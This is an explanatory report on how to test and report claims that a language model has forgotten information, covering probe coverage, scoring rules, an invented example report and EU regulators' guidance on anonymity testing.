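No study has established a minimum number of probes for any forgetting claim. A tester who knew nothing about overlap would need 59 kinds, which is probably too many because the tests that researchers have compared do overlap. We don't know how much lower the number should be, because researchers have compared only a handful of tests of their own choosing, mostly on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and mostly with multiple-choice questions. The evidence supports rules about which kinds of probe can replace each other better than it supports a specific number.

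For a claim that ordinary users will not see the knowledge, a tester probably needs only one or two of the tests that add text around a question, because Che and colleagues' text-level tests agreed closely with one another. Those tests can't replace other question types, which Qian and colleagues found hard to substitute for one another, so the tester should also ask reversed and multi-step questions and collect several replies to each.

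A claim that determined users can't extract the knowledge from a closed model needs all of that, plus a prompt search and a relearning test. If the model is still useful and relearning recovers little, the tester has some reason to expect that untried text-level tests would recover little too, though five of the 65 models in the institute's private test were exceptions. If relearning recovers a lot, the claim may still be true, but the developer needs other evidence for it.

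When a developer publishes a model's weights, the test suite should include any test that people can run on their own computers, even if it overlaps with others. It should cover further training on the forgotten subject, further training on something unrelated, and storing the weights at lower precision, because results from one of these have not reliably predicted results from the others.

The overlap studies are least useful for testing a claim that the model matches one trained without the data. Che and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues had no such reference model, and Peleg and colleagues found nothing that predicted the result of the membership test. A developer who makes this claim has to run a separate membership test and compare the model with a reference on every kind of probe the claim covers.

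For any of these claims, a tester can keep adding kinds of probe, run on models from several unlearning methods, and stop when several new kinds in a row find no leaking model that the earlier ones missed. This count should start again when a new type of unlearning method appears, and the result is stronger evidence if the developer has never seen some of the probes.

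## How test coverage is reported

If a tester tries several new kinds of probe, finds nothing and stops, the tester has to name those kinds in the report. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an unlisted kind of probe found nothing or was never tried.

### What studies test and what they leave out

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which covers work up to 25 August 2026, sorts the evidence in nine studies under six headings. Five concern language models on their own: *TOFU*, *WMDP*, *MUSE*, *OpenUnlearning* and *Leak@k*. The other four concern models that also consult documents, use tools or store memories. Under each heading, the paper records whether a study has a dedicated test, a partial or indirect test, or no test.

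| Heading | What a test under this heading checks | Studies with no such test |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Whether the influence of the target has fallen | 0 of 9 |
| Specificity | Whether knowledge outside the target is unchanged | 2 of 9 |
| Utility | Whether the model keeps its other abilities | 0 of 9 |
| Robustness | Whether the knowledge stays hidden when someone tries to recover it | 1 of 9 |
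| Persistence | Whether it stays away after later changes to the system | 6 of 9 |
| Completeness | Whether the tests cover a list of all the parts and routes that matter | 7 of 9 |

The remaining three studies under persistence and the remaining two under completeness get only partial credit. So none of the nine studies has a dedicated test of whether forgetting lasts, and none has a full list of routes that a reader could check the tests against.

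The credits record what a study tested, whatever the result, so an experiment that recovers the unlearned knowledge still counts as a dedicated robustness test. A membership inference test alone counts as an indirect one. *WMDP* and *OpenUnlearning* get partial credit for persistence because they tested the target again after a change such as further training, but did not follow the model through a period of use. *MUSE* gets no credit for persistence because its test of repeated unlearning requests tracks the knowledge the model should keep and does not check whether the earlier targets are still forgotten.

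These counts cover nine selected studies, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. The reviewers judged which tests to credit from the published descriptions and didn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree. A blank means they found no qualifying test in the report, but the team may have run one without reporting it.

The survey proposes that testers list all the routes to the knowledge before testing and then report two shares:

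test coverage = routes tested ÷ routes listed

pass coverage = routes tested without a leak ÷ routes listed

A tester can give riskier routes more weight if the report explains the weights. A route the tester knows about but cannot reach stays on the list as untested. According to the survey, neither share shows whether the list is complete, and splitting one route into several changes both shares even though the model is the same.

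### More questions do not mean wider coverage

*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys unlearning in models that produce text, images or sound. It sets coverage, alignment and resolution as three conditions for trusting the evidence behind a claim.

Tests have good coverage if they span the different routes to the target and the different kinds of knowledge that the model should keep. A report that rests only on 10,000 direct questions in English about the invented novelist Halvane does not meet this condition. A report with 200 questions of each of five types would have wider coverage with a tenth as many questions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues stress that coverage is more than sample size. They list ten ways in which unlearning or its evaluation can fail, and name poor coverage as the main reason that tests miss five of them, including knowledge that returns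 after further training.

Alignment means that the score measures what the claim is about. A report fails this condition if it searches replies only for the word "beekeeper" and so records no leaks when the model keeps answering that Halvane's father "looked after hives". Scoring tools can also give false positives. A classifier for toxic text may flag harmless discussion of a sensitive subject, and a program that compares faces may react to a change of artistic style.

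A report has resolution if it separates damage close to the target from damage in general. Suppose a developer tests retained knowledge with 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern other novelists from Halvane's circle. If unlearning makes the model fail all 20 and no others, the overall score falls by at most two percentage points, and the unlearning looks precise. The developer needs to report the score on those 20 questions separately. It also needs to report the overall score, because the 20 questions alone could miss severe damage elsewhere.

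### Averages and worst cases

Whether a model passes can depend on how the tester combines results from several kinds of probe. An average score is the mean leak rate over all kinds. A worst-case score is the highest leak rate for any one kind, which is how Feng, Zhang and colleagues define the risk that remains when questions change form. An any-probe score is stricter, and counts a fact as leaked if at least one probe reveals it.

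The table applies all three to five kinds of probe and 100 facts. The figures are invented.

| What the five kinds of probe find | Average | Worst case | Any probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind reveals 50 facts and the others none | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Each kind reveals a different 10 facts | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Each kind reveals the same 10 facts | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The model knows nothing, but each kind wrongly flags 5% of facts at random | 5% | about 7.5% | about 23% |

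The first three rows have the same average, but in two of them someone who tries every probe recovers five times as many facts as in the other. The last row shows that stricter scores pick up more false alarms, so a tester has to combine the reference model's results in the same way as the unlearned model's.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a single-probe score and an any-probe score can differ. The study tested agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools and keep a record of their work. The information to be forgotten was in the agent's stored state, such as its conversation, summaries, plans and saved computations, and was never in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, but the scoring problem is the same.

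Yao and colleagues tested whether an agent forgets information when instructed to, using three sets of tasks. The ordinary probe gave the agent another task, while the stricter score counted a leak if the agent revealed the information under any of six probes.

| Set of tasks | Leak rate with the ordinary task probe | Leak rate with any of six probes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| LongMemEval | 0.38 | 1.00 |
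| ToolSandbox | 0.72 | 1.00 |

On AgentDojo, the ordinary task never required the information the agent had been asked to forget, so the agent's failure to mention it was not evidence of forgetting. A single probe, which asked about the forgetting request itself, drew out the information in 87% to 100% of cases, so the score of 1.00 is not the result of combining six probes that each rarely succeed.

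False alarms are also an unlikely explanation. Yao and colleagues ran every probe on a reference agent that had gone through the same session without the information, and dropped any probe that reported a leak there, including a language-model judge with a false-alarm rate of 34%. The six remaining probes reported no leaks. This is partly a result of the selection, and with 30 cases per set of tasks the true false-alarm rate could still be close to 10%, but that is far below 100%.

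Their rule would be too strict for most tests of a model's weights, because it would exclude nearly every multiple-choice test. A probe that flags 34% of references and 100% of unlearned models is still informative, so a tester can keep it and report the difference between the two rates.

In another experiment, the agent had to choose between two similar providers after the user withdrew an earlier objection to one of them. Yao and colleagues removed the user's original statement but left the agent's own summaries. The agent never mentioned the objection, yet it avoided that provider in 80% of cases, compared with 32% for the reference agent. Any probe that searches for the forgotten words would have scored zero, as would the average or worst case across such probes.

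### A model report

A useful report gives results for each question type at each access level before any combined score. In an invented example, a developer has used unlearning to remove 200 listed facts about Halvane from a model. The developer sells access to the model through a service that shows customers both text and output probabilities.

- **Claim:** Customers of the service cannot get the 200 facts from the model more often than from the reference model.
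- **Reference:** A model trained in the same way on the same data, without the documents about Halvane.
- **Rule fixed before testing:** A cell is leaking if the 95% limits for the difference from the reference are both above zero. It is clean if the lower limit is not above zero and the upper limit is at most 10 percentage points.
- **Effort:** Two outside testers spent 60 hours on the work and used 90 hours of computing on one graphics processor. They did not search for prompts by computer.
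- **Tests the developer had seen:** The developer had the direct questions and the paraphrases during unlearning. The testers wrote the other questions and kept them private.
- **Date:** 1 October 2026. The testers must repeat the tests after any further training, merger with another model, change in numerical precision or new unlearning request, and if the service gains a memory or a document store.

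| Question type | Text only | Output probabilities | Internal activations | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | clean | clean | untested | leaking |
| Paraphrase | clean | clean | untested | untested |
| Gap-filling | clean | clean | untested | untested |
| Multiple choice | clean | clean | untested | untested |
| Another language | clean | untested | untested | untested |
| Several-step | leaking | untested | untested | untested |
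| Conversation | untested | untested | untested | untested |

The next table gives results for the ten tested cells that customers can reach, each with 200 questions. In the text cells with ten replies per question, a single correct reply counts as a leak. In the probability cells, the score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right answer first among four options.

| Cell | Replies per question | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model | Difference in points (95% limits) |
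|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, direct | 10 | 94% | 4% | 5% | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| Text, paraphrase | 10 | 92% | 5% | 5% | 0 (−4 to 4) |
| Text, gap-filling | 10 | 90% | 6% | 5% | 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Text, multiple choice | 1 | 96% | 27% | 28% | −1 (−10 to 8) |
| Text, another language | 10 | 71% | 4% | 4% | 0 (−4 to 4) |
| Text, several-step | 10 | 58% | 31% | 9% | 22 (14 to 30) |
| Probabilities, direct | – | 97% | 29% | 28% | 1 (−8 to 10) |
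| Probabilities, paraphrase | – | 96% | 28% | 29% | −1 (−10 to 8) |
| Probabilities, gap-filling | – | 95% | 30% | 29% | 1 (−8 to 10) |
| Probabilities, multiple choice | – | 96% | 26% | 28% | −2 (−11 to 7) |

The claim fails because customers can still get facts about Halvane by asking multi-step questions. On these questions, the model scored 49 points above the reference before unlearning and still scores 22 points above it. This leak is large enough to pass the stricter threshold needed for ten cells.

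Some clean cells are stronger evidence than others. For direct questions, the results in text rule out an excess of more than about 3 points, but those from output probabilities rule out only an excess of more than 10 points, because lucky guesses add noise. If the scores stayed the same, the testers would need about 1,000 questions to lower the 10-point limit to 5. The clean results for direct questions and paraphrases are also weaker evidence because the developer had seen those questions.

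The testers found the leak under weight changes with a relearning test. They trained the unlearned model and the reference model on 100 of the facts, then asked both about the other 100. The unlearned model scored 64% and the reference model scored 12%. Customers can't change the weights, so this result doesn't contradict the claim, but anyone who later considers publishing the weights needs to know about it.

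The developer could present the same data much more favourably. The average difference over the ten cells is 2.0 points. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval is −0.3 to 4.3, so the developer could truthfully write that it found "no significant leak on average over 2,000 questions". It could also say that the model passed nine of the ten tests.

The two coverage shares depend on which cells the developer lists. Over the 14 cells that customers can reach, test coverage is 71% and pass coverage is 64%. Over the full grid of 28, they are 39% and 32%. If the testers split paraphrase in the text column into 11 kinds, each with no difference from the reference, the average difference would fall to 1.0 point and pass coverage for customers would rise from 64% to 79%, even though several-step questions would leak as much as before.

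A worst-case score of 22 points would reveal the leak, but it would not show that four cells customers can reach were never tested. If a report has room for only one score, the worst case is the safest choice, reported with the name of the cell it comes from and the number of untested cells.

### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, a model counts as anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it, if the likelihood that anyone can extract personal data from it is low enough. A claim of anonymity covers everyone in the training data, so it is broader than a claim to have forgotten one person.

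In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, told those authorities how to assess claims that a model is anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if, for any person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The authorities have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

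The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but its condition applies to any person, so it works like a worst-case score across people. A model that reveals only one person's address would score well on average and still fail the condition.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into practical guidance in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Both bodies name kinds of test as examples and allow others.

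| Kind of test | What it tries to do | EDPB | CNIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regurgitation | Get the model to output its training data | yes | yes |
| Membership inference | Tell whether a given record was in the training data | yes | yes |
| Attribute inference | Work out an unknown characteristic of a person | yes | not listed |
| Exfiltration | Take data out of the model | yes | yes |
| Model inversion | Work back from the model to the data behind it | yes | yes |
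| Reconstruction | Rebuild training records | yes | yes |
| Memory capacity | Measure how much a model of this design can memorise | not listed as a test | yes |

Neither list mentions relearning tests or distinguishes direct questions from multi-step ones, so a developer could run every test in the table and still leave most of the grid empty. The EDPB treats a good result as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried, and CNIL adds that resisting one technique does not show that a model will resist another.

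The EDPB also wants authorities to consider people who have direct access to the model. It accepts that a public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. Ideally, the developer's documents should state who tested the model, when, how, to what extent and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the documents and its own assessment that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance.

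CNIL expects attack tests in most cases for a model trained on personal data. If the model is not anonymous and the provider relies on safeguards around it, such as output filters, CNIL expects tests in every case. It recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. In a flowchart, CNIL (2026) asks for a separate conclusion on each type of personal data in the training set.

CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports in which it has replaced the patients' identifying details. Simple queries extract some of the public text but none of the reports. The hospital may stop testing there, but it must then assume that simple attacks can extract the reports as well. To claim a lower risk for the reports, it has to run the harder tests. Under this rule, an untested cell in the model report above would count as leaking,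 whereas it is left out of an average.

Test results also go out of date as attacks improve, so CNIL recommends that providers regularly check whether their analysis still holds. If an unforeseeable advance later makes extraction possible, a provider that tested properly and documented its work may escape liability, as long as it responds correctly. In serious cases, CNIL may still require it to retrain or remove the model.

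The EDPB issued two further drafts in July 2026. One of them, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets three criteria for anonymous data: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that meets all three counts as anonymous, and failure on any one calls for further analysis. The draft describes periodic reassessment as good practice. Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to consult the EDPB's latest guidance on anonymisation, so the final version is likely to affect how they judge models. However, the opinion also notes that models don't usually contain records that anyone could isolate or link directly.

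The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers the collection of training data and includes measures against memorisation, regurgitation and attacks on models among the relevant safeguards. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB also concedes in the draft that developers cannot yet easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. Both drafts are open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (for the anonymisation guidelines, see Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

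There appears to be no common standard for reporting the coverage of forgetting tests. The two shares in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* are a proposal, and the regulators leave the choice of tests and the acceptable leak rate to case-by-case judgement. In France, the regulator CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and two other partners have started an 18-month project, described in CNIL's *PANAME*, to build a software library for testing the privacy of models. The library will be at least partly open source and is meant to unify how developers run these tests. An authority could then compare two developers' results on the same test, but each developer would still have to state which tests it left out.
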